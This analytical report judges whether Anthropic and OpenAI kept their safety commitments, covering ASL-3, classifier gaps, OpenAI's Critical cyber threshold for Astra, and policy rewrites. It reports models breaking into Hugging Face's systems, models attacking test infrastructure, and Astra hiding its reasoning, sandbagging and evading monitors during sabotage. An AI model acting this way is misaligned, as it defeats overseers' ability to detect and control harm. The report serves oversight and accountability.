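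The argument depends on the date in the fourth step, which Anthropic has not published. The company said only that it chose ASL-3 "in the lead up to" the release. The third step is an inference from timing, and the timing has at least one other explanation. Staff who had to document how the company met each requirement may have noticed that "internal employees" included people whose jobs required working with the weights, and concluded that nobody had meant to promise full protection against them. In that case, no one would have acted in bad faith, but the company would still have changed a requirement because it could not show that it had met the requirement.

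The criticism is softened by the fact that Anthropic still had defences against the employees whom the amendment excluded, because the rule that a second person must approve access to the weights applies to them. Anthropic had only stopped promising that these defences would be adequate, and it said in the new footnote that it would keep strengthening them. thezvi reported that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it again required security to cover insider threats. The exclusion seems to have lasted about nine months, which is more consistent with Anthropic needing more time than with it having given up on the problem.

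Greenblatt did not think a period of weaker security for Opus 4 would cause much harm. But he worried that outsiders had to trust Anthropic about whether it had complied. He gave the company credit for publishing and explaining its amendments, and he considered most other developers' policies worse.

### How the protections have held since

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, though it had left itself free to drop them. By February 2026, it still had no clear evidence that its models posed a high risk with biological weapons, and it could have cited this as a reason to return to ASL-2. Instead, it said it had been improving the safeguards since the launch.

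Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that Anthropic had upgraded its filtering early in 2026, catching harmful requests more reliably at a much lower cost. False alarms remained a problem. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its stricter filters moved users who asked "What is protein?" to a weaker model, though Anthropic soon fixed that case.

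There is also some evidence from real misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its systems had blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity (Mint, *AI for bioweapons?*, 2026). A military research institute was to carry out the work. The safeguards are meant to stop requests like this, but the model's training to refuse could have stopped this one without the classifiers.

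The worst failure became public in August 2026, when Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations. They produced around 133 million exchanges.

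A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the slower monitors that were supposed to catch what the classifiers missed never received the traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even people seeking help with known chemical or biological weapons. It thought such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

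Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found a handful with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. This is reassuring about what happened, as long as the model's first pass didn't miss anything important, but the safeguards were not the reason for the lack of harm.

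The gap also conflicts with what Anthropic wrote in May 2025. Anthropic promised then to keep an inventory of where its models were deployed and to check that the classifiers worked in each place. It said it would consider an output classifier failure that let harmful queries get answers worse than a period when universal jailbreaks were available, and that it expected such failures to be rare. The classifiers were off for users of the feedback platforms for eleven months. Anthropic also promised that any less protected version for trusted users would have other controls of equal strength, such as vetting and logs. Vetting on these platforms was often weak, and although raw transcripts survived, the setting kept the affected traffic out of every review system.

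This may not have broken the policy. Version 2.2 applied for about the first nine months, and the red-teaming criterion covered only generally accessible systems, which the feedback platforms were not. Anthropic could also argue that its contractors were never "trusted users" in the policy's sense. If so, 50,000 people fell outside every category that the standard protected against, so it is more comfortable to conclude that the company fell short by accident.

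Contractors caused a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few of them had exploited a flaw to get an API key (a credential that lets software use a model directly) and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any model weights.

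Anthropic disclosed a gap in its risk assessment that it could probably have kept secret. Its February Risk Report had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the feedback platforms. In August it corrected that rating to low and admitted that there were probably other problems of this kind that it had not found. The blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), called the correction a "quiet retroactive downgrade", and most news coverage led with a different part of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that he would have expected some mistakes at least this bad, but not that the company would choose to reveal them all. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's external oversight body, had the power to request an outside review of the report and had not used it.

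### Grading the case

Outsiders learn most about a developer from an activation if the developer could easily have decided against it. Five questions help to judge whether it could have, and the answers differ for the two halves of the ASL-3 Standard.

| Question | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic fix the requirement beforehand? | Mostly | No |
| Was the trigger outside its control? | No | No |
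| Was compliance costly? | Moderately | Unclear |
| Could outsiders verify it? | Partly | Hardly |
| Would an insincere developer have acted differently? | Probably | Probably not |

Anthropic listed no change to its deployment criteria between October 2024 and the launch, but it decided late how to interpret them. A developer with weaker classifiers could have chosen a looser interpretation and also passed. Anthropic changed the text of its security requirement eight days before it had to comply in public, so meeting the new version is weak evidence that it keeps its commitments.

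Anthropic largely controlled whether the protections were triggered, because it wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the results and chose the launch date. The outside red-teamers' reports put some pressure on Anthropic, but only because it had asked for them and took them seriously. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could rule out CBRN-3 capabilities in Sonnet 4 or other models weaker than Opus 4, which suggests that it had discretion over which models required the protections.

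Anthropic could have found that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold. That freedom makes the case a weaker test, but it also makes the result more interesting. Greenblatt thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely to have crossed the same threshold and had much worse safeguards. If he was right, Anthropic could easily have avoided the stronger protections, as its competitors were already doing, but it activated them.

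**Cost.** In a review nine months later, Anthropic said it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Neither the review nor the announcement mentioned a delayed launch. The protections did require extra computing and a security staff of one employee in twenty, and false alarms annoyed customers. But some of the security staff would have been protecting trade secrets anyway, and a few bounties at the maximum amount cost less than an engineer's salary.

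Anthropic's statement deserves some weight because a company that wanted credit for a sacrifice would have described a larger one. But the statement also supported Anthropic's argument at the time that ASL-3 had been manageable while higher levels might be impossible without help from governments and competitors. Either way, the case shows how Anthropic behaved when its promise was easy to keep. Anthropic never had to hold back a finished model because it lacked safeguards, so the case doesn't show whether it would, which is what outsiders most need to know.

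Anthropic credits the RSP with pushing it to develop the classifiers. If it had started later, they might not have been ready, and it would then have had to delay Opus 4, restrict it or break its commitment. Starting early was good preparation, but it made complying easier, so Anthropic's compliance is weaker evidence that it would keep a commitment when doing so is harder.

**Verification.** Anyone with an account could ask Opus 4 dangerous questions to see whether the classifiers blocked them, and skilled attackers had a financial reason to try. The published tests also gave outsiders specific claims to dispute. But Anthropic kept private its detailed threat models and its account of how the safeguards worked on partners' platforms. Outsiders also couldn't have found the contractor gap by testing the public product, because the classifiers were working there during the eleven months they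 were off for another large group of users.

Outsiders had even less evidence about security. Anthropic held several general certifications, such as ISO 27001, for which auditors had examined its security management. These show that it ran an organised security programme, but not that the programme would stop a criminal group from stealing a model. Outsiders also could not find out how many employees the amendment had excluded.

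**What an insincere developer would have done.** Activating ASL-3 brought publicity that made Anthropic look responsible and its model look powerful. One commenter on Greenblatt's post suspected that such policies exist for exactly those two purposes. An insincere developer might well accept a moderate burden for that publicity. It would have been less likely to build classifiers that irritated paying customers, keep them for over a year without clear evidence of danger, and then disclose that they had been off for 50,000 people. It would have had little reason to act differently from Anthropic on security, since it would want to protect its weights from rivals and would be happy to narrow an inconvenient requirement beforehand.

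### Separate conclusions for deployment and security

The activation is moderate evidence that Anthropic will apply promised deployment safeguards when the burden is manageable, even if it could plausibly avoid the trigger. If a sincere developer would have done the same with a probability of 0.9 and an insincere one with a probability of 0.5, the Bayes calculation used earlier would raise a 50% belief in the company's sincerity to 64%. The contractor gap hardly changes that figure, because it looks like a mistake and Anthropic disclosed it. But it lowers confidence in the company's ability to carry out its intentions, and the same mistake would be much more serious with a more dangerous model.

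The security measures are weak evidence that Anthropic will keep its commitments. Anthropic did real work and described it in useful detail, but it narrowed the requirement just before claiming to have met it, and outsiders could check almost none of the result. If the probability of seeing this evidence is 0.9 for a developer that keeps its commitments and 0.8 for one that doesn't, a 50% belief that Anthropic will keep its commitments would rise only to 53%. Greenblatt's claim that Anthropic was already out of compliance before then remains unproven and should not count as a breach. Anthropic could still resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the date it concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4, the share of employees the amendment excluded, and what its auditors found when they compared its controls with the old wording.

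## OpenAI's responses to its High and Critical thresholds

Anthropic never had to stop work to keep its ASL-3 commitment, but OpenAI promised in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework to stop work if a model reached its Critical threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached that threshold in cybersecurity.

### High in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI first treated a system as High in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It applied the High safeguards for biology as a precaution, without firm evidence that the system could help a novice make a biological weapon.

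It took the same approach to cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence of a High capability but could not rule one out. The model was its first to reach the preset warning scores on all three of its hacking tests:

- In professional-level hacking puzzles, it matched the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex.
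- It scored 90% at finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.
- It completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks, compared with 8.

OpenAI considered success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. The security company Irregular also found that the model could not solve any challenge in a harder set of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI could have cited either fact to conclude that the model was below High, much as Anthropic later did with CB-2, but it applied the safeguards.

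These measures required little of most customers. Logged-in users had access to the model's hacking abilities by default, under automated monitoring, and only those who often used the riskier ones had to prove their identity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published before the launch, said the company was already planning as though each new model could reach High.

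### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

Within days, critics accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard required at its High threshold. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, saw no sign of the required protections against misalignment. These protections guard against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety work.

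OpenAI replied that it needed these protections only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of steps without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

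Both sides can cite version 2. Its entry for High cyber capability lists risks in one column and safeguards in the next. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risks column, where OpenAI warned that a model with long-range autonomy might get around OpenAI's monitoring and sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it runs models. In the safeguards column, OpenAI called for protection against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment" without making autonomy a condition. OpenAI can argue that the condition still applies because it described the safeguards as "risk-specific", so if only an autonomous model poses the risk, a model without autonomy doesn't need the protection.

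Other parts of the document support the critics. In a separate table, under the cautious heading "Potential response", OpenAI said it would require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category. It didn't make autonomy a condition there either. An appendix also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. OpenAI seems to have expected to make that argument in its safeguards report, not to use it as a reason to skip the report.

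The critics' reading therefore fits the text better, though the breach may have been small. OpenAI could perhaps have complied by writing up the same evidence about autonomy that it gave the press. The duty also concerned internal use, so its force depended on how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model.

OpenAI also used different standards of proof for cyber capability and autonomy. It applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold, but it did not apply the misalignment safeguards because the model had not demonstrated autonomy. It admitted having no definitive test of autonomy and relied on stand-in tests and staff judgement. The system card said that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Those results fall well short of the framework's definition of autonomy, which requires a model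 to be able to carry out something like a whole cyberattack unaided. But OpenAI would have found it much harder to rule out autonomy than to say that the model hadn't demonstrated it.

In the same system card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research tasks when told to. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was an argument of this kind.

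The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 and its own framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The promise to halt

If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

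A model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find zero-days (flaws that nobody knew about) and build working exploits for them "of all severity levels", in many well-defended real-world systems and without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI did not define the "further development" it must halt when a model reaches Critical. The term could mean all work on the model or only more training, and OpenAI made no exception for safety tests. It also did not say whether it must halt when it suspects that a model has reached Critical or only after a formal determination. The halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it hasn't built them, though a separate rule requires it to have adequate safeguards during development.

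OpenAI had not expected these questions to still be open when it reached Critical. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI's legal framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, defined its highest cyber tier in nearly the same words as the Preparedness Framework but included no equivalent duty to halt. A regulator that held the company to the legal framework would have had little basis for demanding a halt.

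### From the intrusion to Astra's release

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models it was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Four days later, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several experts thought those models had already reached Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had operated independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and chained several zero-days together. But he acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because a model might have to show that it can take deep control of an operating system. His doubt concerns only the first way of reaching Critical, so the intrusion might still have qualified as a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

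OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition, but said it would publish a technical report after its review. That was a reasonable answer so soon after the disclosure. OpenAI had assessed one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The other was an unreleased system, which OpenAI still had not designated as Critical by 1 September, when it called Astra the first model at that level. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the intrusion.

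On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let other Astra work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would follow its framework by slowing Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, but the framework required a halt.

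OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other workloads that had not yet moved to the more secure environments. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that other research and product work also continued. She wrote that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

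OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It now had the sort of evidence that Johnston had found missing in July. Astra had broken out of a well-defended browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In another test involving 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, it found and used two zero-days.

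OpenAI began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

### Whether this was the promised halt

OpenAI did not halt Astra's development in the ordinary sense of the words. Whether it broke its promise depends mostly on when the duty began.

| Possible start of the duty | Reason for choosing it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | The intrusion showed a Critical capability | Paused some training and tool use |
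| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical | Paused only the Astra work that failed its new controls |
| 1 September | OpenAI made its formal determination | Published its safeguards the same day and prepared to release Astra |

The September date is the most favorable to OpenAI. Version 2 had no general rule that an unclear result counts as a crossing, so if that date is used, OpenAI did not have to halt in August and did more than it had promised. But the halt clause then placed no burden on it. OpenAI chose when to restart its largest run and when to make the determination that could have stopped it, and it restarted the run four days before the determination.

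OpenAI's practice suggests that the halt should have begun on 7 August. It had applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold. It wrote in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it had done this with other models "out of an abundance of caution". If suspicion is enough to trigger the High safeguards, it should also be enough to trigger the halt, since the danger at Critical is greater. On that reading, a partial pause fell short of the promise. OpenAI could reply that its list of new controls on 7 August already specified what Critical required, but then the halt would have ended on the day it began.

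A partial pause had advantages over a complete one. OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out how capable it was and whether the safeguards worked, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Running a model under strict isolation and close monitoring may also carry little risk. These are good reasons to interpret the clause by its purpose, but OpenAI didn't use them to argue for that interpretation. It didn't mention the duty to halt in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September.

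### The missing Critical standard

The halt was due to last until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. The closest thing to one in its announcements is a section of *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, about the safeguards that Critical capabilities require. It sets two aims for OpenAI's safeguards. They must robustly prevent malicious users from developing zero-day exploits or carrying out complete attacks against well-defended systems, and they must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own.

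OpenAI did not say what test results would show that it had met either aim. Its post of 18 August was more specific about monitoring. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI also said it had set "higher bars" for safety and security before restarting the large run, but it did not specify them in the announcement.

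The clause required OpenAI to specify the standard but not to publish it, so the company may have had a detailed version internally. If so, outsiders have to trust OpenAI about whether the standard has been met and the halt can end.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had similarly objected that the High standard required little more than safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that could describe the right standard for any dangerous capability. OpenAI used the same phrase when it declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Those safeguards were clearly stronger than the ones for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the phrase doesn't specify how much stronger they had to be.

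OpenAI was better prepared for its High thresholds than for Critical. It published its plans for High in biology in June 2025, a month before it launched ChatGPT agent, and it started planning for High in cybersecurity before any model reached that level. But it was still moving work into secure environments after it had concluded that Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold.

### OpenAI's case for releasing Astra

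OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers to detect misuse, and added monitors that could stop the model if it acted without authorisation. At first it offered the advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later.

OpenAI reported that Astra improved greatly on GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol.

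These results support the claim that Astra behaved more safely than Sol, but they are weaker evidence that it was safe enough for its greater abilities. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, an answer may not be useful, and the other layers might catch the user, but the example shows why OpenAI needed those layers to work.

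One of them had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the release, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra was better at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

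OpenAI stressed that most of these findings came from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI deserves credit for the disclosure, but the model's good behaviour on other tests is less reassuring if it can hide its reasons for behaving well.

OpenAI also said that the production safeguards it had at the time would probably have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. This suggests that the company's main failure was not applying its existing protections to the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

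### How much the commitment changed

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That estimate did not cover all of OpenAI's computing, so The Next Web overstated it by calling it "a fifth of the machine". Forlini cited experts who put the cost of computing for the Hugging Face investigation at $4 million to $15 million, but OpenAI would have paid that even without an if-then commitment.

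The same problem affects most of the August measures, because OpenAI had two reasons to act at once.

| Measure | Reason that OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Pausing research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | The intrusion |
| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks | The intrusion and Astra together in August, mainly the intrusion in September |
| Holding back the largest training run | Both, along with rapid progress in its research |
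| Applying the strictest security to all Astra work | The finding that Astra might be Critical |
| Monitoring all uses of Astra that involved tools | The finding that Astra might be Critical |

OpenAI's explanations were not entirely consistent. It told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. It did not give the dates of the two-week pause, which could have begun or ended before the finding about Astra.

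Any developer whose models had just attacked another company would have been under great pressure to secure its systems, so OpenAI would probably have made most of the pauses even if it had never promised to halt. The commitment's clearest effects were narrower. It gave OpenAI a defined level to test Astra against, prompted a public warning within a day, and led to stricter controls on that model than on others.

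### Grading the case

The five questions applied earlier to ASL-3 give mixed answers for OpenAI's two cyber thresholds.

| Question | High, February 2026 | Critical, August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI fix the requirement beforehand? | Mostly | Only the duty to halt |
| Was the trigger outside its control? | No | Partly |
| Was compliance costly? | Probably not very | Yes, but largely because of the intrusion |
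| Could outsiders verify it? | Partly | Hardly |
| Would an insincere developer have acted differently? | Probably not | Perhaps |

At the High threshold, OpenAI deserves some credit for applying the cyber safeguards when it could have argued that the model fell short of it. Announcing a narrow interpretation of the misalignment requirement on the day it released the model counts against it about as much, though an insincere developer might easily have done both.

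At the Critical threshold, the intrusion made it hard for OpenAI to say nothing, but OpenAI still decided whether and when to determine that the threshold had been reached. Its announcement on 7 August is the best evidence in its favour. Its largest run was still on hold then, and critics could have cited the halt clause to demand that it stop everything. An insincere developer might have waited, or argued that Astra had not shown exploits "of all severity levels". The formal designation on 1 September is weaker evidence, because by then the run had restarted and OpenAI was about to advertise Astra as its most capable model.

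Outsiders could test the released model's refusals, but they could not see which research OpenAI had paused, how long the pause had lasted, or what OpenAI had required before restarting. They also could not check whether it had specified the standard that was supposed to end the halt.

Suppose the probability of acting as OpenAI did in August and September is 0.7 for a developer that keeps its commitments and 0.6 for one that doesn't. The first figure is below the 0.9 used for Anthropic because a developer that took the halt clause seriously would probably have explained how it was complying. With these illustrative numbers, someone who was 50% confident that OpenAI keeps its commitments would become only 54% confident. OpenAI gave up more than Anthropic had for ASL-3, but outsiders learn less from the sacrifice because OpenAI had a strong separate reason to make it.

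### The announced rewrite

On 18 August, while its largest run was still on hold, OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together and to reflect what future models could do. It intended to involve outside organisations. The Next Web noted that in July OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework.

OpenAI had expected to make a revision before any model reached Critical, so one was overdue. The revision could supply the missing standard or remove the duty to halt. No new version seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026.

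OpenAI described some of its new practices in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a blog post published on 18 November 2026. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. It also believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Some of these practices could form part of a Critical standard, but OpenAI wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions at these stages.

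OpenAI has since proposed a stricter sequence for the whole industry. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна), the company wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold, starting by showing that they can monitor their models well enough. OpenAI was still building the safeguards for Astra when it found that the model might have crossed the threshold, and it released the model despite a decline in how well it could be monitored.

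OpenAI also said in November that it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Because holding back a model is costly, this is better evidence than the August pauses that OpenAI will make sacrifices for safety. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will follow a written threshold, because the company attributed the decision to its general standards, not to the halt clause.

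## Spotting commitments changed before they apply

When OpenAI rewrites its Preparedness Framework, it could specify the missing Critical standard or delete the duty to halt. If it deletes the duty, it can no longer break it, and outsiders can't see whether it would have stopped. The earlier Bayes calculation showed that compliance is weak evidence of sincerity when the developer could have amended the requirement first. Outsiders can judge the developer by the original requirement only if they notice the change and keep the old text.

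### Four changes that remove a test

AI developers have made four kinds of change to their if-then commitments, which a simpler promise can illustrate. Suppose parents promise to take their daughter to the doctor if her temperature reaches 38.5°C. At 38.4°C, they could raise the threshold to 40°C, promise only a phone call, say they will decide later what a fever requires, or describe the visit as something they hope to manage. None of these changes would break the promise, and some might be sensible, but nobody would find out whether the parents would have made the trip.

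Anthropic raised a threshold in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post from that month, and the discussion below it compare the first policy with version 2.0. Under the first policy, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could succeed at more than half of a set of tasks that were steps towards copying itself and surviving on its own. Each task would take an expert two to eight hours. In version 2.0, this ability became only a checkpoint for further tests. Anthropic said it no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3.

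A developer can also narrow the required safeguards, as Anthropic did when it excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard covers, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4. Widening an exception has a similar effect. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", but only after consulting governments. Its example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A year later, Anthropic replaced this clause with its broader exception for cases where rivals lack equivalent safeguards.

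Leaving safeguards undefined is harder to notice, because the developer doesn't have to change the policy's text. Anthropic never defined its ASL-4 safeguards, and OpenAI had not specified a Critical standard when it found that Astra might need one. Nobody can say what would breach a commitment when its safeguards are undefined.

Finally, a developer can turn a commitment into a goal or a recommendation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) did this with protecting model weights from theft by states. Anthropic now recommends this protection to the whole industry at its higher thresholds, but it writes of all its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

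### The promise to define ASL-4

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Before training an ASL-3 model, it would define both the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 and the "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model approaching them. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, traces what became of the promise.

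Anthropic ended this commitment in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, arguing that thresholds don't naturally come in levels, so tying them together would add "unnecessary complexity". Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections 52 days after the change, without having published the ASL-4 evaluations.

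When Lovely asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. It did, but it didn't define the evaluations. Anthropic's own changelog also lists the commitment as ending in March 2025, not October 2024.

Anthropic withdrew the promise before the launch, so it did not break it. It might have complied even with the old wording, since it applied ASL-3 as a precaution and never determined that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. But if Anthropic had published its warning signs for the next level in 2025, outsiders would have known in advance what result should count as reaching that level. They lacked that information when Anthropic decided in 2026 that its Mythos models fell short of CB-2.

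It is only partly fair to say that Anthropic made this change "quietly". It recorded the withdrawal of the old promise in the changelog inside the policy. But on its policy web page, it summarised version 2.1 as "minor updates" and listed the new promise to reconsider its thresholds without mentioning the withdrawal.

### How to compare two versions

An assessor should compare the complete old and new texts, including footnotes and definitions, because Anthropic made both its 2025 change on insiders and its wider exception for rivals there. For each old duty, the assessor should note whether the developer kept it, deleted it, made it conditional or moved it to a list of goals. A redline, which marks every insertion and deletion, makes this quicker, but it is less useful after a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, because nearly every line has changed.

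The table below lists the most important changes. "Days" is the number of days from the revision to the release, or another relevant date, of the nearest model affected. "Looser" means the developer's obligations became less strict, and doesn't imply that the change was wrong.

| Version and date | Clause | Direction | Nearest model affected | Days | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | Looser | None known | – | These abilities don't need ASL-3 |
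| RSP 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance ends | Looser | Claude Opus 4 | 52 | Thresholds don't come in neat levels |
| OpenAI version 2, 15 April 2025 | OpenAI may lower safeguards after a rival's unsafe release | Looser, with conditions | None known | – | The risks from other developers may change |
| OpenAI version 2, 15 April 2025 | Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk | Looser | None known | – | Other OpenAI policies will cover it |
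| RSP 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Looser | Claude Opus 4 | 8 | The main threats don't depend on insider theft |
| RSP 3.0, 24 February 2026 | AI R&D-4 and the implied duty to pause end | Looser | Claude Mythos Preview, first used internally | 0 | One company can't contain the risk alone, and thresholds proved ambiguous |
| RSP 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Doubling AI progress means doubling total progress, not researchers' productivity | Settles on the harder reading | Claude Mythos Preview, announced publicly | 5 | Readers found the wording unclear |
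| RSP 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve reviewers | Stricter | None in particular | – | None |
| RSP 3.3, 26 May 2026 | CB-2 reworded | Mixed | Claude Mythos 5 | 14 | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
| RSP 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Threshold for automated research reworded | Mixed | Models in the August Risk Report, as of 15 July | 7 | The old wording could count steady progress as a crossing |

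The short gaps between policy revisions and model launches are weaker evidence than they seem, because they could arise by chance. If a developer launched an important model every 60 days and revised its policy on random dates, each revision would have a 23% chance of falling in the 14 days before a launch. With five revisions, as Anthropic made between February and July 2026, the chance of at least one falling in that window would be about 74%. A short gap means more if the developer changed the particular clause that the new model was about to test, as Anthropic did with CB-2.

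A hasty comparison can also produce a false accusation. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* first claimed that Anthropic had treated its original threshold for autonomous replication as only a warning line. An Anthropic employee disputed this, and another reader checked the documents and found that the threshold had applied to a broad class of tasks, while the warning line concerned five specific ones. Anthropic had therefore not clearly changed its policy, and the author withdrew the claim. The reader still thought the five tasks made a poor warning line, since a model could pass few of them and yet succeed at most tasks of that kind.

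### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

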